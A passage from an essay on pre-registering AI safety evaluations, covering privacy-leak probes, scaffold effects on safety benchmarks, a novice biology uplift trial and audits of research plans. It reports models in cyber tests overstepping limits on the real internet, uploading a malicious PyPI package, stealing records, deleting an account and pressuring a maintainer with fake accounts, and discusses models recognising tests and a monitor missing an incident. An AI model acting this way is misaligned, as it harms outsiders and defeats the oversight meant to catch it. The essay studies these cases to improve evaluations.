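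Even so, the campaign's overall verdict was "failed" for only four defences and "undetermined" for the other three. For those three, some of the punctuation probe's shuffled controls fell slightly outside the permitted range. The overall verdict required every probe to pass its controls on every seed, so one out-of-range control made the whole result undetermined. A customer who saw only that verdict would not learn that the next-character probe had detected a breach in all seven defences.

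A better rule checks each probe's controls separately and then combines the results in this order:

1. If any probe with valid controls exceeded its threshold, report a breach.
2. If none did but a required probe is missing or failed its controls, report the result as undetermined.
3. If every required probe worked and stayed under its threshold, report a non-detection.

The plan must also correct for the number of probes, because each added probe would otherwise lead to more false breaches in the first step.

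A popular method trains a neural network to estimate the mutual information between the private text and the messages, which is how much one reveals about the other. The reanalysis also rejects treating an estimate near zero as a sign of safety, because this method, like a differential privacy audit, gives only a lower bound. Politis and Pappas consider a client that sends one of 256 equally likely symbols with no protection. The message reveals all 8 bits, but the estimate is zero if the network always outputs zero. In the decoy study, the estimate was similarly almost exactly zero for a set-up in which an attack beat the baseline by 0.76 points.

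### Stronger observers

Suppose one attacker sees only the activations and another sees both the activations and the gradients. The second attacker can ignore the gradients and run the first one's attack, so any breach by the first is also possible for the second. A non-detection with the first attacker does not rule out a breach by the second, who may be able to use the gradients. For example, the decoy system passed when the attack used only activations and failed when it also used gradients. A proven upper limit on what the second attacker can learn also applies to the first.

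The attacker's knowledge of the defence matters as much as what it can see. In one set of tests with LLM-Attack Suite, the defences compressed each activation from 768 numbers to between 64 and 256. An attacker who knew exactly how the compression worked still recovered an average of 19% to 69% of the tokens, depending on where the researchers split the model. If a defence's code is public, passing a test against an attacker without that knowledge would be weak evidence that it works.

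Politis and Pappas found a similar problem with a defence that multiplies the activations by a secret matrix before sending them. Someone who intercepted the traffic without the matrix recovered 3.71% of the tokens. But the server needs the matrix to undo the multiplication, so an intruder on the server can read the original activations from its memory. The result is therefore a non-detection only for someone watching the network. The 3.71% is also an average over three sessions, and the worst had a rate of 5.73%. If the privacy claim covers every session, the plan should set its threshold for the worst one.

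The email plan covers an attacker who can type the opening words of an email and read the model's reply. If the company later publishes the model's weights, an attacker could also examine its internal activations or train it further, and the evaluator would have to test those attacks before making claims about them. If she had already found a breach, she would not need to repeat the original test, because anyone with the weights can also type in the opening words.

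## Applying the method to safety claims

Developers make three kinds of safety claim about a model: that it lacks a dangerous ability, that it behaves well, and that a safeguard stops people from misusing it. An evaluator has to decide which claim she is testing, because a reply that supports one claim can provide no evidence for another.

| Claim | Success | Negative | What could hide the problem |
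|---|---|---|---|
| The model lacks a dangerous ability | The evaluator did her best to draw the ability out, and the model stayed under the threshold | The model reached the threshold | Poor prompts, missing tools or refusals |
| The model behaves well | Bad behaviour stayed under the permitted rate in situations like those of real use | Bad behaviour exceeded that rate | The model recognised the test |
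| A safeguard holds | An attack that works without the safeguard failed with it | Attacks got through more often than the plan allows | A weak attack |

Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 questions about growing a dangerous virus. The refusals support the claim that its safeguards work, but they don't show whether the model could have answered. An evaluator who scores them as wrong answers will therefore underestimate a capable model. To test both the model's ability and its safeguards, she needs one campaign with the safeguards off and another with them on. The first is also a positive control for the second, because it shows whether the model can answer the questions when the safeguards aren't blocking it.

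### Good behaviour inside a scaffold

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, David Gringras tested whether models that behave well on their own still do so inside a scaffold. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick, answered 2,617 questions in four set-ups. In the direct set-up, the model simply answered. In ReAct, it could reason in steps and use three simple tools, such as a calculator. In the multi-agent set-up, a second copy of the model criticised the answer and the first could revise it once. In map-reduce, the model split the question into parts, answered each separately, and combined the answers.

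The questions came from benchmarks for social bias, truthfulness, refusals (whether a model declines dangerous requests without declining harmless ones) and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever opinion the user expresses). Gringras collected 62,808 answers and excluded 2,696 of them, mostly because a provider had served the wrong version of Gemini. The plan was to compare each scaffold with the direct set-up and treat a difference as negligible if the data showed it was no larger than two percentage points.

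| Set-up | Safe answers | Difference from direct, in points (95% interval) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 75.9% | | |
| ReAct | 75.1% | −0.8 (−1.2 to −0.2) | Negligible |
| Multi-agent | 75.0% | −0.8 (−1.5 to −0.2) | Negligible |
| Map-reduce | 68.6% | −7.3 (−8.1 to −6.4) | Lower score |

Large effects in opposite directions cancel out in these averages. Under the multi-agent scaffold, truthfulness rose by 4.1 points, but accuracy on bias questions whose answer was in the text fell from 84.9% to 67.9%. Under map-reduce, Claude Opus resisted sycophancy 16.8 points less often and Llama 4 resisted it 18.8 points more often, while the average over five models barely moved. Gringras also compared each scaffold on each benchmark, and only four of the 12 comparisons met the two-point standard. The "negligible" results therefore count as successes for a claim about this mix of models and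 questions, but a developer could not cite them as evidence about its own model.

Running these benchmarks through the map-reduce scaffold does lower scores, but the drop is a poor measure of behaviour because much of it came from damaged questions. Most of the questions were multiple choice, and the scaffold usually lost the answer options when it split a question. When Gringras restored the options for 200 questions and five models, four of the models regained between 40% and 91% of what they had lost, and Llama 4 regained nothing.

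The scoring method also mattered. Software could check the multiple-choice answers against a key, but answers to the refusal benchmark, 19.3% of the total, had to be judged. The plan assigned this to a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, and required blinding, so software first removed traces of the scaffold and of the tested model's identity. An earlier version of the paper had departed from the plan by searching for typical phrases to detect refusals. The two methods agreed poorly (κ = 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

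Phrase-matching would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. For example, it showed a 14.2-point "boundary softening" in DeepSeek's refusals, where the judge found a 3.6-point change in the opposite direction. It also flagged 39.3% of the scaffolds' intermediate calls as leaking information, while the judge flagged 4.4%. This is probably because phrase-matching misclassifies long-winded reasoning inside a scaffold as partial compliance. Because the plan named the judge, Gringras had a reason to prefer its results whatever they showed. The judge can still make mistakes. A second model agreed with it on about 95% of a sample of answers, but a small check with a third found only moderate agreement, and no human rescored the answers blind.

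Gringras published a table of deviations from the original plan. The plan's sycophancy questions turned out to test factual knowledge about AI, so Gringras replaced them in an addendum after data collection had begun. Gringras also added a sixth model before unblinding, which is when a researcher learns which results belong to which condition. A configuration error capped scaffolded answers at 1,024 tokens instead of the planned 2,048. This is the same kind of fault as the 40-word cap in the email case, and it probably cut off many of Gemini's answers. On the refusal benchmark, 695 of the 1,656 Gemini answers with detailed logs ran to at least 1,000 tokens.

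Claude Opus 4.6 was both a test subject and the main tool for building the test software. Without its answers, the drop under map-reduce shrinks to 5.6 points but remains clear. Gringras also estimated the reliability of a single overall safety score at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The interval ran from 0 to 0.88, so a developer should not base a release decision on such a score.

### A biology trial with 153 novices

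A model that answers biology questions well may still be of little use to a beginner in the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with the laboratory work needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The study randomly assigned 153 people, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group, with 77 people, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 people had only the internet. Everyone worked alone on harmless versions of the tasks, for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

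The researchers registered the trial before the participants started. The primary outcome was completing three tasks: keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three. The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher rates, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Their data rule out the planned effect as a difference in percentage points, which was the registered estimand, but not as a ratio. The 95% interval for the difference, calculated from the published counts, runs from about −10 to 7 points, which excludes the planned gain of 21.6 points. The interval for the ratio includes the planned effect, a little more than a doubling. The results differ because when only 6.6% succeed without help, doubling that rate adds only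 6.6 points.

The finding of no significant difference therefore supports only the limited conclusion that models from mid-2025 did not enable a large share of novices to finish the work. Hong and colleagues write that AI "did not substantially increase" completion. That is fair for the difference in percentage points but too strong for the ratio, since most biosecurity experts would call it substantial if twice as many people could build a virus. The result is negative for the claim that AI improves completion, but the claim that AI gives no meaningful help is undecided, because the trial tested for a benefit and set no margin below which a benefit would be negligible.

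*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes stricter rules for such trials. Under these rules, researchers choose the smallest increase in harmful ability that matters, recruit enough people for 95% power to detect it, and use an equivalence test before they claim safety. The paper's example is a fivefold increase. The biology trial's interval excludes an increase that large, so with that margin the trial would have been evidence of safety. But a model that quadrupled the number of successful novices would also pass.

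Other results suggest some benefit. In the cell task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without (p = 0.059). The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked across four tasks. Using a statistical model that combined all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI raises success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42 (range 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is exploratory.

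The team changed one threshold after the laboratory work had ended, lowering the virus task's requirement from 100 billion to 20 billion copies of the viral genome per millilitre. They had given participants too little DNA, so they based the new figure on what their own staff could achieve. This deviation is defensible because they did not yet know who had used AI and so could not choose a figure that favoured one group. They did know that few people had succeeded overall, which is why they replaced the registered statistical test with one suited to small counts.

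### Thresholds in developers' reports and policies

Developers usually publish a report with each major model, and many use it to argue that the model is not dangerous. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies to write *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for how these reports describe tests of chemical and biological knowledge. Under one criterion, a developer must at a minimum describe the results that would have "falsified" its conclusion. For full credit, it must also state whether it registered that interpretation publicly or with a credible third party.

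Read literally, the standard would let a developer earn full credit by admitting that it had registered nothing. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which arises because their standard grades the reporting and not the quality of the tests. The admission would still be useful, because readers would know that the developer had been free to choose its interpretation after seeing the results.

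In an invented example of a good answer, a developer sends its decision rule to the British and American government institutes before testing. The rule moves the model to a higher risk level if at least three of five conditions are met. The conditions include that the model beats the average expert on two or more benchmarks, that it raises novices' success by at least 30 percentage points, and that at least 40% of the red team's attempts to bypass its safeguards succeed.

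The rule is precise, but a large breach on one measure can leave the overall risk level unchanged. A model that raised novices' success by 60 percentage points would stay at the lower level if it met only one other condition. The rule can also miss large relative increases. From the biology trial's starting rate of 6.6%, a 30-point gain would be more than a fivefold increase, so a tripling would not meet the threshold. A developer could avoid both problems by letting any sufficiently severe result raise the risk level on its own, and by setting a limit on the relative increase as well as the absolute one.

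AI developers set thresholds in their safety frameworks, which are policies on what the company will do if a model becomes dangerously capable. As quoted by Vaccaro and colleagues, OpenAI tracks whether a model can "provide meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices trying to create biological threats, and Anthropic tracks whether a model would "significantly help" people deploy weapons of mass destruction. Both thresholds predate the tests, but words like "meaningful" and "significantly" leave much of the decision until afterwards. The biology trial's upper limit of 2.62 could be above or below such a threshold. The companies also use different tasks and criteria, so their results are hard to compare.

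Some plans are too dangerous to publish because they describe how to test someone's ability to cause mass harm. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that government AI safety institutes store such plans securely and review them before data collection. This review would also provide the early outside criticism that makes registered reports useful.

### Drawing out what the model can do

Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to report the prompts, tools, time and token limits, and any safeguards active during a test. They cite a 2023 study by Davidson and colleagues, in which techniques such as teaching a model to use tools sometimes improved scores as much as switching to a much larger model would have. An evaluator who skips these techniques may conclude that a model lacks an ability that a determined user could bring out.

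In the biology trial, the novices did the elicitation themselves. All participants had four hours of training in using AI, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for the models to examine. Individual use over the eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens. Hong and colleagues required "engagement" for one supporting analysis, but a single web search qualified. Heavier users were no more successful with the cell task, so low use may not explain the result. Still, the trial is evidence about beginners who use AI as these participants did, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst case.

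When elicitation is weak, failure to find an ability is not valid evidence that the model lacks it, but a result that found the ability still stands. Under STREAM, evaluators report their elicitation, but its quality is not a condition for accepting a result. A pre-registered plan could make it one. For example, an evaluator might accept a result that found no ability only if the model refused fewer than 2% of the questions and the evaluator's set-up matched the best published score on a harmless test of similar difficulty.

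### Tests with an unplanned internet connection

In 2026, Anthropic found that a misconfiguration had left some of its cybersecurity tests connected to the internet, although the instructions said there was no access. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet and reported three incidents on July 30. It later found a fourth in runs that the first search had missed. It found no others as serious in a wider search of about 481 million records.

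In the worst case, as Anthropic describes it, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One of them leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional target with almost the same name, downloaded the company's user records and deleted an account.

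The exercises were supposed to measure hacking ability within a closed network. A run in which the model spent hours on the real internet did not measure that, so its score is invalid whether or not the model found the hidden text. The models' attacks on strangers are still valid evidence about their behaviour, even though the set-up was faulty and nobody had planned to test for such attacks.

The uneventful runs are much weaker evidence. The first three incidents came from six runs, or about one in 23,500 of the runs that Anthropic reviewed. Anthropic counted runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and many models may never have noticed the open connection, so this figure does not measure how often models misbehave once they are online.

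A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gives a more useful rate. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately switched on internet access, as it usually did. In nine of 43 runs (21%, 95% interval 11% to 35%), Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people or organisations. AISI (2026) reports that in the most serious run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it, but no harm resulted.

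Both organisations have since tightened their procedures. AISI no longer enables internet access by default, and Anthropic's outside partners must meet certain requirements before testing unreleased models without cybersecurity safeguards. These requirements work as a gate, but they are meant to protect outsiders rather than keep the results valid. A simple check before each run could serve both purposes. The software would try to reach a public website from inside the test network, and if it succeeded, the evaluator would stop and record the run as blocked.

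### When the model recognises the test

If a model can tell that it is being tested, its good behaviour may not carry over to real use. Its bad behaviour is ambiguous too, because a model that attacks a target it believes is fake might not attack a real one. Anthropic first explained the incidents this way. The models' written reasoning had described the internet as a simulation, and Anthropic accepted this as what they believed. By September it had changed its mind, and it now thinks it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs.

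Two experiments led to the change. In one, researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the PyPI incident one piece at a time. The copies classified 79% of it as coming from real systems, whereas the model in the incident had clearly recognised such evidence only three times. In the other, the researchers replayed the incident from just before the model committed to the upload, adding signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead with the upload stayed at about 45%.

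Telling the model bluntly that the server was live and public stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. But Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that, in AISI's replays of the other incident, the model continued even after learning that its target was a real person with no part in the test. The two scenarios differ, so neither result shows how the model would respond to such a warning in general.

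Anthropic's usual pre-release checks had not revealed behaviour this severe, but they had never included a cybersecurity exercise with mixed signs of whether it was real and no permitted solution. The earlier clean results may still be valid, but they covered too few situations to support a general claim that the model behaves well. Anthropic has since added a simulated exercise of this kind to its standard tests. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%.

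The newer models took harmful actions only after writing that their surroundings were simulated, which this time was true. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, advise evaluators to count such actions as important evidence against a model anyway. This seems right, because Mythos 5 gave the same justification while attacking real systems in the PyPI incident. The improvement from 80% to 30% is harder to interpret. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models behave better. The models may be better trained, or they may notice that they are in a test. If the second explanation is right, the clean runs support a safety claim only about tests that a model can recognise.

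Dropping every run in which the model mentions a test would be a mistake, because the model's reasoning is part of its behaviour and models don't write down everything that influences them. A plan could instead copy Anthropic's second experiment and randomly assign runs to a version with strong signs of reality or a version with weak ones. If the rate of harmful actions differed between the versions by more than a margin fixed in advance, the evaluator would not accept the overall rate as a measure of behaviour in real use. None of the evaluations described here had such a rule.

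A model's mistaken reasoning can also defeat a safeguard. Anthropic checked whether its monitoring systems would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. The filters on one of its released models would have blocked all three. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the PyPI incident because it would have misclassified the environment as simulated based on that reasoning. In judging a claim that this monitor catches serious misconduct, that miss matters more than the two incidents it would have caught. Anthropic already knew about all three attacks when it ran the check, so the filters' result doesn't show how they would handle a previously unseen attack.

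## Whether pre-registration works and who enforces it

Pre-registration is useful if it changes what evaluators do or lets others see departures from the plan. Registered AI evaluations are too recent to show how often either happens, so most of the evidence comes from psychology and medicine.

### Fewer positive results

If researchers sometimes adjust an analysis until it produces a positive result, registered studies should report fewer positive results than unregistered ones. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) describes three earlier comparisons from psychology, by Scheel and colleagues, Schäfer and Schwarz, and Toth and colleagues, and adds a fourth. The table shows the share of positive results.

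| Comparison | Type of registration | Registered studies | Other studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues | Registered reports | 44% | 96% |
| Schäfer and Schwarz | Both types | 64% | 79% |
| Toth and colleagues | Both types | 48% | 66% |
| Van den Akker and colleagues | Ordinary registration | 69% | 68% |

The gap is widest for registered reports, which journals accept before the results exist. Part of the gap probably arises because early acceptance commits journals to publishing negative studies that might otherwise have gone unpublished.

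Van den Akker and colleagues excluded registered reports to isolate the effect of registration itself. They paired 193 registered studies with 193 unregistered ones on similar topics from the same year, and found almost no difference in positive results. The average effect was smaller in the registered studies (a correlation of 0.29 against 0.36), but the difference was not statistically significant. Schäfer and Schwarz had found a much larger difference, with a median correlation of 0.16 in registered studies and 0.36 in unregistered ones.

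However, the team counted results differently for the two groups, which weakens the comparison. For registered studies, it counted one result per registered hypothesis. The other studies had no such list, so it counted nearly everything in the results section, including minor findings that their authors had less reason to improve. This may be why only 68% of those results were positive. The 99% interval for the difference in effect size runs from 0.12 lower to 0.04 higher, so a real reduction is also possible.

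The team did find that registered studies were larger, with a median sample of 216 against 116. Their sample sizes were also more often based on a power calculation (55% against 23%). Larger samples could be valuable in safety testing, where a small test is more likely to miss a harm.

Parapsychology is close to a negative control, because most scientists doubt that telepathy and similar effects exist. One of its journals adopted a forerunner of registered reports in the 1970s. According to *Registered reports* (2019), 8.4% of 131 tests in these early registered reports were significant, compared with 28.4% of 232 tests in ordinary papers. If no such effects exist, about 5% of tests should be significant by chance, and the 95% interval for the registered reports (4.0% to 16.8%) includes that rate.

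All of this evidence is correlational, since nobody randomly assigned researchers to register. Van den Akker and colleagues point out that people who choose to register may be more conscientious, so they might have reported fewer false discoveries anyway. The studies also looked for an excess of positive results, whereas the worry in safety testing is an excess of reassuring ones. A comparable study of AI evaluations would test whether registered evaluations find more leaks and harmful behaviour than unregistered ones.

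### How often researchers depart from their plans

In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) examined every article that the journal *Psychological Science* published with a pre-registration badge between February 2015 and November 2017. They set aside 11 of the 38 plans because they could not identify the final version or it lacked basic details, such as the analysis. Of the remaining 27 studies, two followed their plans and one disclosed every deviation. The other 24 (89%) had at least one deviation that the authors did not fully disclose. These included changes to the statistical analysis in 13 studies and to the rules for excluding data in 12.

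Some deviations were trivial. One team had planned to test 80 children, tested 81 by mistake and said so. But later work suggests the problem persists. In *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* (2024), only four papers, 28% of the sample, followed their plan or disclosed every deviation. In sports science, more than two-thirds of registered studies contained a hypothesis missing from the plan, according to *The Uptake of Preregistration* (2026).

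Medicine has a longer record and stricter rules, but similar problems. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale et al., 2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015. It compared each article with the trial's protocol or registry entry and accepted any declared change. Even so, 58 trials (87%) misreported at least one outcome. The articles correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and they added 365 undeclared new outcomes.

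*Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) combined many audits, nearly all from medicine. It estimated that 29% to 37% of studies have a discrepancy in a primary outcome and 50% to 75% in a secondary one. Many of the audits did not record whether researchers had disclosed the change, so these figures include disclosed changes.

These audits were possible only because the plans were on file. They show that registration helps outsiders detect changes, but not how well it prevents them. Measuring prevention would require knowing how often researchers who don't register change their plans, and those researchers leave no plan to compare with what they report.

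### The debate in machine learning

In *Preregistering NLP research*, van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021) proposed pre-registration for natural language processing (NLP). They found only four papers in the field's main archive that mentioned the practice, and only two of those shared a plan of their own. They drafted pre-registration questions for different kinds of study and encouraged the field to adopt registered reports.

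Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux replied in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) with a dialogue between two invented philosophers. The sceptic argues that NLP researchers reuse the same public datasets, so requiring registration before data collection would limit each dataset to one registered study. His opponent answers that the field relies too heavily on old benchmarks and would benefit from new test data. The sceptic also worries that researchers will file plans just to claim a topic, which could discourage others from doing the same study and checking the result.

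Søgaard and colleagues conclude that registration should be compulsory only for confirmatory research where mistakes have serious consequences, such as work on software for legal or medical decisions. Many safety evaluations would meet that condition, because a wrong result may lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, 2023) designed a pre-registration form for researchers who train a model on some data and test its predictions on the rest. In an example from earlier work, a model could predict with nearly 100% accuracy whether a social media post would be shared at least ten times. When the task was to predict the number of shares, the model explained only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who tried both tasks could publish whichever result looked better.

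Hofman and colleagues' form has two parts. The researcher records the question, the data and the measure of success before training, then records the finished model and any changes to the plan before opening the test data. Hofman and colleagues watched six doctoral students use the form in 90-minute sessions. One student came to prefer a different way of filling in missing values but kept to the registered one. But when asked what they would do after a disappointing test score, three students described reusing the test data in ways that could bias the result. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the form improves research, but it suggests that a form alone does not teach people why they should not reuse test data in these ways.

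For AI safety evaluations, there appears to be no published count of how many are registered, only Gringras's impression that hardly any are.

### Objections and replies

Some critics say that AI experiments are too easy to run for registration to matter. Vaccaro compares them with meta-analyses, which pool published studies and take little effort to redo. Registries for meta-analyses have wide support because researchers can still choose which studies to include. Søgaard and colleagues make the stronger objection that, in a fast-moving field, other people soon rerun an experiment and correct its mistakes. That works for public models and benchmarks, but not for an unreleased model that only the developer and a few invited evaluators can test.

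Researchers can also write the plan after seeing the results. In the dialogue by Søgaard and colleagues, Hippocrates examines a group of wounded soldiers, drops the hypothesis that fails and registers the one that already fits. Vaccaro argues that disclosing the pilot history and sharing raw outputs make cheating riskier but cannot prevent it. Registering the plan before the model exists gives better protection, where the evaluator can arrange it.

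Critics also object that registration favours significance tests over estimation and prediction. Vaccaro replies that a plan can just as easily specify an estimand, a measure of prediction error or a decision threshold. The email plan, for example, sets a limit on the number of leaks and uses no significance test.

A harder objection to answer is that any plan selects one combination of model, prompt and settings from thousands. Vaccaro accepts that no single study can cover them all. She suggests registering a set of combinations and a rule for summarising the results, such as reporting the worst case. Reporting the worst case suits claims about safeguards, because an attacker will use whichever prompt works best.

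Registration might also discourage exploration. The sceptic in the dialogue cites a study of a multilingual language model that found knowledge transferred best between languages with similar structures. The researchers could hardly have predicted every pattern worth examining. The usual reply is that researchers may explore freely if they label the work as exploratory. The sceptic answers that if registered papers earn more respect, supervisors will steer students towards safe predictions.

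The available evidence is mildly reassuring. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers rated 29 registered reports and 57 ordinary papers. They judged the registered reports more rigorous and found no difference in novelty or creativity. But they rated only finished papers, so the study could not account for ideas that nobody pursued.

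Confidentiality is a more serious problem for safety tests than for most research. A developer that sees the test prompts in advance can train its model to handle them, and a plan for testing weapons knowledge may contain dangerous details. The evaluator can keep the plan secret until the test is over by registering it privately or publishing only its hash. If the prompts must stay secret permanently, the evaluator can still publish the claim, sample size and threshold, but someone she trusts would have to check the prompts.

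### Who can hold an evaluator to the plan

| Who checks | What they can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The authors alone | Compare the paper with their own records | They can overlook or hide a problem |
| A public registry | Preserve the plan and its date | It usually does not compare the plan with the results |
| A confidential third party | Read a secret plan and compare it with the results | Readers have to trust its judgement |
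| A journal | Reject or correct a paper that departs from the plan | It may not check, and company reports can bypass it |
| A regulator | Require a plan and penalise departures | It needs legal powers and staff to do the checking |

Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, shows how much careful authors can find by checking their own work. Kwon planted bugs in eight code files and tested whether AI reviewers found them, with three runs per file. The reviewers found the planted bug in 14 of 24 runs after one round of review, and in 18 after a second round in which they saw each other's findings. In a control, where the second round had no sharing, they found it in 22. The plan allowed Kwon to credit sharing with an improvement only if it beat this control, so Kwon withdrew the claim that sharing helped.

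Kwon then found errors in the paper's account of its registration. A draft cited a section of the original plan that described the control, but no such section existed because Kwon had added the control in an addendum. The addendum had been sealed, but the seal was hard to find because its hash was on the second line of the original plan's seal file, not in a separate file where a reader would expect it.

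The audit also found a more serious problem with the scoring rule for a competing review tool. Kwon had sealed the final version four minutes and 17 seconds after scoring began, when seven of the eight units already had scores. Two earlier versions were lost, so nobody can tell what changed. A public registry that preserved each version would have shown the changes. Kwon kept the numbers but no longer describes that comparison as pre-registered.

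Checking a paper against its plan would not have caught every problem. Kwon's original analysis treated the 24 runs as independent, although they came from only eight files. That analysis gave two significant differences, with p-values of 0.017 and 0.019, which a corrected analysis raised to 0.0625 and 0.109. Kwon chose the correction after seeing the data and reported both versions. An overseer who insisted on the original analysis would have made the paper worse, so whoever enforces a plan also needs to understand the statistics.

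Journals can enforce plans most strictly through registered reports. According to *Practical routes to preregistration* (2025), more than 300 journals offer the format, and authors may make only minor changes to their plans, with an editor's approval. Journals have enforced ordinary trial registration much less strictly. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* (2019) found that 92 of 559 published trials (16.5%) were registered only after the study ended, even though leading journals had required earlier registration since 2005.

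Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 misreported trials, and the journals published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter. *The Lancet* published 80% of the letters it received, after an average delay of 150 days. All five journals had endorsed a guideline that requires authors to declare changed outcomes. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* describes a separate trial in which researchers sent registration details to peer reviewers but found no reduction in discrepancies. Journals would probably have to assign someone to compare each paper with its plan.

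A government AI institute could enforce plans for dangerous tests without publishing them. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues propose only that such institutes store the plans and review them before data collection. To enforce a plan, an institute would also need to see the results and have the right to announce any departure from the plan. Otherwise, a developer could file a strict plan, ignore it and still advertise that the test was pre-registered.

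A regulator could make registration compulsory. Goldacre and colleagues note that the United States and many other jurisdictions already do so for clinical trials, but their audit shows that a legal duty to register does not ensure accurate reporting. For experiments on AI agents, Vaccaro wants funding agencies to consider making registration a condition of grants, and conferences to ask authors who did not register to explain why. She cites the rules for medical trials as a precedent and mentions no existing requirement for AI. Her proposals concern academic research and do not address whether a law or code of practice requires AI developers to register. A duty to test models or publish the results would not be equivalent to a duty to register, because a developer could comply without fixing its criteria in advance.

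Reporting standards can encourage pre-registration more gently. *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) creates a common record for evaluation results that are now scattered across company reports, papers and leaderboards. Its framework, based partly on a review of 52 papers, lists "development and design preregistration" as part of an evaluation's design and includes the protocol among the pre-test items to report. But the cards leave commitments made before a test to separate registration systems. Reuel and colleagues wanted to avoid fields that evaluators could not fill from published material, and they do not require anyone to complete every field.

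The cards were applied to more than 100,000 results from 5,816 models, and 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result. Developers who omit such settings are unlikely to volunteer a dated plan. Each card could include a link to the plan, or the word "none" if there isn't one. This would let readers count how many evaluations have a plan, though it would not prove that anyone followed it.
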